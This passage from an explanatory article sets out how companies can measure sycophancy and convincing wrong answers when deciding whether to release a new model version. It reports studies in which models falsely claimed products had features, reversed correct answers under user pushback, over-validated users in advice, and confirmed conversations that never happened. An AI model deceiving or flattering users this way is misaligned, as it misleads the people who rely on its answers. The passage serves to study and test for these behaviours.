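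The critics reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted more of the corrected model's wrong answers. That could happen even as its accuracy rose. The programming results are less vulnerable to the criticism. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

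### Other comparisons of approval and outcomes

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two models much like A and B. Both were versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, that advised customers in a simulated online shop. The customers, played by another language model during training, could see prices but had to ask the chatbot about features such as screen resolution. One version learned from satisfaction ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings that also took into account a simulated outcome of the purchase.

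Two hundred people then tried the chatbots, rated them out of 5, learned whether their purchase met their requirements, and rated them again:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have concluded that the versions were equally good. The outcome here was a verified fact, since each product either had the required feature or lacked it.

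The group's later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what a model trained on immediate satisfaction told customers. When its information showed that a product lacked the feature, the model claimed the product had it 67.9 percent of the time, up from 11.8 percent before training. When it had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. A simple false claim was enough to mislead these customers because they had no way to check it. The figures come from small models trained for a narrow task, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a current commercial product.

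People also accept many wrong answers from widely used models. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged answers by GPT, Claude and Gemini models to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions where no model matched the official solution, the students judged the wrong answers correct 68 percent of the time. The study was small and didn't compare the models with earlier versions, so it can't show whether the models had become more convincing.

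### From results to a release decision

Before seeing any results, the company should decide how large a gain would matter and how large a loss it would tolerate. If it would accept a loss of at most two points in accuracy, the result for B isn't precise enough. The measured change is zero, give or take 5.1 points, so B could have lost more than two points. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 1,900 questions. In the table below, "same" means that the margin of error rules out any change large enough to matter. If the margin is too wide for that, the company needs more questions before it can use the table.

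| Correctness | Approval | False approval rate | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Same or down | Right more often, like A | Release if it passes the other tests |
| Up | Up | Up | Fewer mistakes, but harder to spot | Release only if users accept fewer wrong answers in total, and none of the new mistakes is serious |
| Up | Same or down | Same or down | Right more often, but less pleasing or harder to check | Release, or improve the explanations first |
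| Up | Same or down | Up | Users reject more right answers and accept more of the mistakes | Hold back and improve the explanations |
| Same | Up | Same or down | Users recognise more of the right answers | Release as clearer, without claiming better accuracy |
| Same | Up | Up | More convincing mistakes, like B | Do not release |
| Same | Same or down | Any | No gain in accuracy or approval | Keep the old version unless the new one has another advantage, such as cost, and false approval has not risen |
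| Down | Any | Any | Less accurate | Do not release, even if users prefer it |

When correctness and false approval both rise, the company has to count how many wrong answers users accept. With the old version, users accept 120 wrong answers per 1,000 responses. A version as accurate as A gives 200 wrong answers per 1,000, so users accept more wrong answers than before if they accept more than 60 percent of those 200.

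A model can improve even as its approval falls. Suppose a new version is right 80 percent of the time, but its answers are terse, and users accept only 80 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Its approval is 70 percent, five points below the old version's. But out of every 1,000 answers, users accept 640 right ones, up from 630, and 60 wrong ones, down from 120. A company that released the version with higher approval would reject the new one.

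This can happen when developers train only for correctness. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found that people in a hurry had difficulty checking the solutions this training produced. Training the model to write solutions that a smaller model could check made them easier for people to check too, but the model lost some accuracy. To avoid this loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solution so that it is easier to check. The paper reports no loss of accuracy, but the method has not yet been tested with people. A company that tries it should measure false approval again, because a clearer explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

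Even a version in the top row of the table needs a test for sycophancy before release, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed. A version can answer neutral questions more accurately than its predecessor and still agree more often with users' mistaken beliefs.

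## Testing whether answers follow the user's beliefs

If a company tests how a model responds to users' stated beliefs by having experts score a random sample of real conversations, a more agreeable version can look more accurate because users are often right. This can happen even though the scores are verified and the sample contains users' beliefs in their true proportions.

Suppose an evaluator asks two versions the same questions in three ways:

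| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 70% correct | 70% correct |
| User states the right answer | 82% correct | 90% correct |
| User states a wrong answer | 58% correct | 45% correct |
| Accuracy in use, if users are right 80% of the time | 77.2% | 81% |

The old version's accuracy in use is 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 58, or 77.2 percent, and the new version's is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 45, or 81 percent. Experts who scored real conversations would report a gain of almost four points. But both versions answer 70 percent of neutral questions correctly, so the gain comes only from the new version following users' beliefs more often. A program that repeated every user's belief would score 80 percent.

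The new version improves only when users were already right. In 1,000 conversations, it confirms 720 of the 800 correct beliefs, up from 656 for the old version, but gives the right answer to only 90 of the 200 mistaken users, down from 116. It is more accurate overall only if users are right more than about 62 percent of the time. On hard tax questions where users are right 40 percent of the time, its accuracy would be 63 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the old version.

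In real conversations, users' beliefs correlate with the truth, so a model can score well by copying them. The evaluator has to break this correlation by asking every question in all three ways. The gap between the second and third rows then measures how closely answers follow beliefs. It is 24 points for the old version and 45 for the new one.

Training on correct answers can even teach a model to copy the user's answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses training examples in which users propose the right answer to an arithmetic problem and the model confirms it. A model trained on these examples also learns to confirm wrong answers. Checking the examples for accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the answers in them are all correct.

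### The three conditions in practice

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real searches. They asked each question neutrally, then added "I believe the answer is Yes" or "I believe the answer is No". The models could reply yes, no or uncertain, and the researchers tested each model with its reasoning mode on and off.

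A user's wrong belief lowered accuracy in five of the six settings, by at most 5.2 points. The net change was small because much larger changes in both directions partly cancelled out. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 12.1 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones and 18.4 percent to "uncertain", but many of its other answers became correct. Some of these changes were probably random. An evaluator can estimate how many by asking the neutral question twice and counting the answers that differ.

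A model that changes a correct answer to "uncertain" doesn't endorse the user's mistake, but it no longer gives the user the correct answer. An evaluator who counted only wrong agreements could mistake this hedging for an improvement. Turning reasoning on made all three models less likely to hedge in this way. It also made them more likely to change an uncertain answer to the user's wrong one, which Qwen did 56.1 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues also told the models to judge the facts independently, which raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not raise DeepSeek's or Doubao's.

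The wrong beliefs should be tempting. Few models would agree that the coat will cost £7, but £50 is a mistake that people make. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) used wrong answers that people typically give to probability problems, with or without a justification. Some of the models that did best on the original problems, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to the wrong answer when it came with a misleading justification. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for beliefs stated with and without a justification.

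### Pushback after an answer

SycEval, a test published by Fanous and colleagues in 2025, measures how models respond when users object to their answers to mathematics and medical questions. A simulated user contradicts the model's answer, and in stronger versions also claims expertise, adds an argument and cites an invented source. SycEval calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive", and counts both as sycophancy. Another version puts the objection in the user's opening message, before the model has answered. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that models agreed more often when the objection came first.

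Jittham (2026) defines two rates in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*. The capitulation rate is the share of all answers that the model reverses after an objection. The sycophantic capitulation rate is the share of all answers that change from right to wrong.

The second rate can mislead when one version is more accurate than the other. Suppose the old version gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, the new version gets 800 right, and each abandons a fifth of its right answers under pressure. Their sycophantic capitulation rates, as shares of all 1,000 questions, are 14 and 16 percent, so the new version looks more sycophantic only because it started with more right answers. Dividing instead by the number of answers that were right at first gives 20 percent for both.

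Jittham asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then always told them the opposite was true. The sycophantic capitulation rate ranged from 13 to 27.5 percent. On average, 19.4 percent of answers changed from right to wrong and 6.1 percent from wrong to right. But with only two possible answers, a user who always contradicts the model is right whenever the model was wrong. Measured against its accuracy without pushback, OpenAI's o3 reversed about a quarter of its right answers and about a quarter of its wrong ones, so it was about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. These shares are rough because the published figures are inconsistent. The average changes imply a 13.3-point fall in accuracy, but the reported fall is 6.3 points.

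Ideally, a model would abandon its wrong answers much more readily than its right ones when challenged. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the permitted reply length determines whether a model gives in or corrects itself under pushback, so the evaluator should allow replies of the same length as the product does.

It also helps to show the model both answers side by side, without saying which is the user's. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) notes that models often defer to a user's objection in conversation, but choose the better answer more reliably when they see both together. If a model prefers £48 side by side but gives in to £50 in conversation, ignorance of the right answer alone doesn't explain its mistake.

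Grading errors can look like sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) repeated SycEval's strongest objection on 400 questions. When GPT-4o graded the responses, 93 counted as sycophantic, but only 40 did when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same responses. The team's own judge found no sycophancy in 20 of those 40, and the team checked these 20 by hand. In nine, the model had properly corrected a mistake, and in the other 11 it had kept its correct answer but the grader had marked the new wording as wrong.

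### The Pander Score

A model can also partly give in to the user. If the shopkeeper insists on £50, the model might reply that £48 is only "probably" right, and a count of reversed answers would miss this change.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure these smaller shifts. They took 349 claims about the world and had two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, write 32 messages about each, some sceptical and some convinced. After the tested models had replied, the same two models judged how probable each message (*v*) and each reply (*c*) made the claim sound. For each claim, Botas and colleagues fitted the line

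log odds of *c* = α + β × log odds of *v*

where the log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that replies don't follow the user's view at all, and a score of 100 means that they move as far as the user does.

Suppose a model treats a claim as 50 percent likely when the user seems undecided. Another user sounds 90 percent sure of the claim, which is a log odds of 2.2. With a score of 28, the reply's log odds rise by 0.28 × 2.2, or about 0.62, so the reply presents the claim as 65 percent likely. With a score of 70, it presents the claim as 82 percent likely.

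The test covered 18 models. The table gives the August 2026 results for six of the eight flagships:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

The instructions ask for work that assumes a claim is true, like the shopkeeper's request for a sign announcing a return to the old price. Botas and colleagues counted only requests where the truth of the claim matters. All 18 models scored higher on these than in conversation, so an evaluator who tests models only with questions will miss much of the problem. A model can do the work and still correct the claim. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a more accurate figure.

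The score measures how closely replies follow the user's view, so it needs no ground truth. A model that repeated false claims regardless of what the user believed could therefore score 0. The score also depends on the judges. With GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge, every model scored 6 to 34 points higher on instructions than with Gemini 3 Flash as the only judge, although the ranking hardly changed. A company comparing two versions of a model should use the same messages and judges for both.

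### Long conversations and memory

The Pander Score uses single messages, but users can repeat themselves, get upset or mention their seniority. In *FIGS*, a simulated user does these things over five messages, adapting to the model's replies. A model fails a sycophancy scenario if it gives in without good reason, flatters the user or recommends something the evidence doesn't support. Failure rates for eight recent models ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 percent. About 94 percent of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply.

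These rates don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. This made the test harder, probably especially for DeepSeek, which was also one of the eight models.

The test also measures coldness. When Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failure rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent, but its failure rate in scenarios that called for acknowledging the user's feelings rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. An instruction that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided this rise but led to somewhat more sycophancy.

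Many products also use information from earlier conversations, while tests usually start with none. Jain and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each on average. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without context from these conversations, and measured how often the replies found no fault with the user. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the conversations revealed about the user, increased agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable even when the context was an invented conversation unrelated to the user.

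*OP-Bench* (2026) adds a kind of agreement that only a product with memory can show, in which the product confirms that the user once told it something even though its records contain no such conversation. An evaluator can test for this by having users refer to events that never happened.

The models in Jain and colleagues' study are no longer current, and the effect varied too much between them to predict it for a new model. The evaluator therefore has to run the belief tests both with and without realistic memories. If an update changes both the model and its memory, as the GPT-4o update did, testing the old and new models with both the old and new memory will show which change made the answers more agreeable.

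### Effects of wording

Adding a belief to a question adds words, which can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the belief. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, andrejfsantos (2025) gave multiple-choice science questions to Mistral 7B, a small model. Its accuracy fell from 75 to 41 percent when the user suggested a wrong option, such as "Answer B". But accuracy also fell when an irrelevant sentence mentioned a wrong option, such as one about a shop called Answer B. After allowing for the added text and the repeated label, the author attributed about 22 points of the 34-point drop to sycophancy.

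This result comes from one old model, and the subtraction assumes that the effects are additive. An evaluator can still easily copy the controls: use several wordings, state the answer itself instead of its letter, and include an irrelevant sentence that mentions the same answer.

### Different behaviours under one name

Two tests of sycophancy may measure different things. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 studied open agreement with a checkable claim, while only one studied implicit deference to a user's abilities. SycEval ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested, but ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice, ranked it the least. The tests used different versions of Gemini and different tasks, so both rankings could be right. A company that reports less sycophancy should say which behaviour it measured.

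Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. They suggest calling the measured behaviour "agreeableness bias" unless people have judged it. This objection matters more for flattery and tone, where the effect on the listener is part of the question, than for facts. If the model changes £48 to £50 because the shopkeeper said so, the answer is wrong even if nobody finds it fawning.

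### When a user's belief is evidence

A rational answerer shouldn't always ignore what a user thinks. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(user says this if it is true) ÷ P(user says this if it is false)

Suppose a model gives "yes" a 70 percent chance of being the right answer, and the user says "no". If users are right 80 percent of the time on such questions, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", they are four times as likely to say "no" when it is correct as when it isn't. The odds of "yes" fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of about 37 percent, so the model should change its answer. If it had been 95 percent sure of "yes", it would still be about 83 percent sure and should keep its answer.

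This is an argument for the new version in the opening example, whose accuracy in use did rise. But users often ask because they want an independent check. If the model says "no" mainly because the user did, the user may treat the reply as a second opinion and become too confident. Users are also right much less than 80 percent of the time about common misconceptions such as the £50 coat. A model can use the user's belief openly by also saying what it would have answered without it.

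Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate a model's response to evidence from its deference to the user. They ask the model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user. They treat the difference between the last two answers as the effect of pleasing the user. GPT-4o mini's log odds rose by 0.398 in total, but only 0.075 of this came from replacing the third party with the user. The same replacement added 0.624 for Llama 3.2 3B. Starting from 50 percent, increases of 0.075 and 0.624 would raise the probability to about 52 and 65 percent, respectively.

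The researchers also ask each model for the other probabilities in Bayes' rule and check whether its final answer follows from them. Sycophancy sometimes brought the answer closer to the one those probabilities imply, because the model had given the evidence too little weight and the user's opinion happened to move it in the right direction. Neither measure needs a known correct answer, so both work for moral questions. But a model can reason consistently from a bad starting point. A user's opinion may also deserve more weight than a stranger's, for instance about how the till in the user's own shop works.

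Shapira and colleagues found that a model that resists users' claims may simply be reluctant to change its answers. They gave newer models claims that contradicted the models' answers and were sometimes correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, they adopted it 27 and 98 percent of the time. Opus 5 looks much better on a sycophancy test, but it also ignored most claims from the source described as trustworthy. Telling models to be less sycophantic made them less responsive to both users and trustworthy sources.

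The results also cast some doubt on the idea that models agree in order to please the user. A user's false claim influenced the model's answer about as much even when the model was told that only a private grader would see it.

An evaluator should therefore add a fourth condition, in which the user supplies good evidence. The shopkeeper could include the page of the till's manual showing that the till takes the discount off the old price. A version that rejects £50 when the shopkeeper only asserts it, but accepts it with the manual, is responding to evidence. If a version rejects £50 both times, it has only become less likely to change its answer.

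### Personal advice

Whether to apologise to a sister may be a question with no verifiable answer. But a request for advice can include parts that an evaluator can check, such as the deadline for contesting a will, and the evaluator should score those parts separately.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on 3,027 requests for advice. The 11 models validated the user's feelings or perspective 72 percent of the time, while people who answered the same requests did so 22 percent of the time. The models avoided giving direct guidance in 84 percent of replies, compared with 21 percent for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88 percent, compared with 60 percent for people.

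The human figures are a reference point rather than a target, because people who answer strangers online may be too blunt, and a frightened user may need more comfort than they offer. Pulipaka and colleagues object that ELEPHANT can count justified warmth as a failure. Cheng and colleagues leave open how a model should ideally behave. If a new version's validation rate falls from 72 to 60 percent, the model has become less validating, but the score doesn't show whether its advice is better.

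ELEPHANT's other method doesn't need a human standard for each reply. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a quarrel, choosing posts whose writers the community had cleared. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's side. Each model then had to say, for both accounts, whether the writer was in the wrong:

| | Rewritten post: "not wrong" | Rewritten post: "wrong" |
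|---|---|---|
| Original post: "not wrong" | Sides with whoever is writing | Agrees with the community |
| Original post: "wrong" | Consistently takes the other side | Blames whoever is writing |

If one person in the quarrel was at fault, a model that clears both contradicts itself, and the evaluator can see this without knowing who was to blame. The models cleared both writers in 48 percent of pairs on average. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Llama 3 8B. These models are now old, but a company can easily run the same test on new ones.

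The model's two answers contradict each other only if both accounts contain the same facts. If the rewritten story leaves out the insult that began the quarrel, a model could reasonably find each writer not at fault. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, and the forced choice doesn't let the model say so. An evaluator should have people check the pairs and let the model answer freely for at least some of them.

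A lower score doesn't prove that the advice has improved. Suppose the old version clears both writers in 40 percent of pairs and the new one in 10 percent. The new version may agree with the community more often, or it may blame everyone who writes to it, or consistently side with the person who behaved badly. Reporting all four cells of the table helps distinguish these cases. Even a model that correctly judges who was wrong can still give bad advice about what to do next.

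### Community verdicts and later outcomes

A community's verdict is more useful than a thumbs-up because it doesn't depend on the model or the user's satisfaction. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed, the models were on average 46 percentage points more likely than human commenters to validate the writer, avoid direct guidance or accept the writer's framing. But the verdict is one group's opinion after hearing one side, and Cheng and colleagues warn that Reddit's judgments reflect Western, especially American, norms. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using panels from the places where the product's users live and keeping only cases on which the panels agree.

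The evaluator can also check what happens to people after they receive advice. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did this in a randomised trial of a well-being app for students. Over time, students with the app reported slightly less loneliness and a slightly greater sense of belonging than those without it. Such a trial can reveal harm that a rating at the end of a conversation would miss, for example when flattering advice feels good but prolongs a quarrel.

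Follow-up surveys lose participants, however. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and only 439, or 37 percent, completed a second survey about a year later. Suppose 70 percent of those who return say that the advice helped. The share of all participants who benefited could then be anywhere from 26 percent, if nobody else did, to 89 percent, if everyone else did. The study used a statistical correction for dropout, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who left.

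Products also change during long trials. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, the researchers had to retrain part of the chatbot and temporarily lost access to participants' meal records. A company comparing two versions should keep both unchanged during the trial and randomly assign users to them.

The test should also choose a concrete outcome in advance, because a user persuaded by the model may describe a bad result as a good one. For example, if a user asks about a conflict with her sister, whether they are speaking again after three months is better evidence than whether the user feels vindicated, and the sister can confirm it. But ending contact is sometimes the right decision, so even this outcome isn't the correct answer in every case.

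To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 65 percent in the share of quarrels resolved, the company needs about 1,470 completed follow-ups for each version. If only 37 percent of people return, it has to enrol about 4,000 people per version. Few companies will wait three months for the results before every release, but they can run the flipped pairs in a day. They can use occasional follow-up trials to check whether the versions that do better on the flipped pairs also leave people better off.
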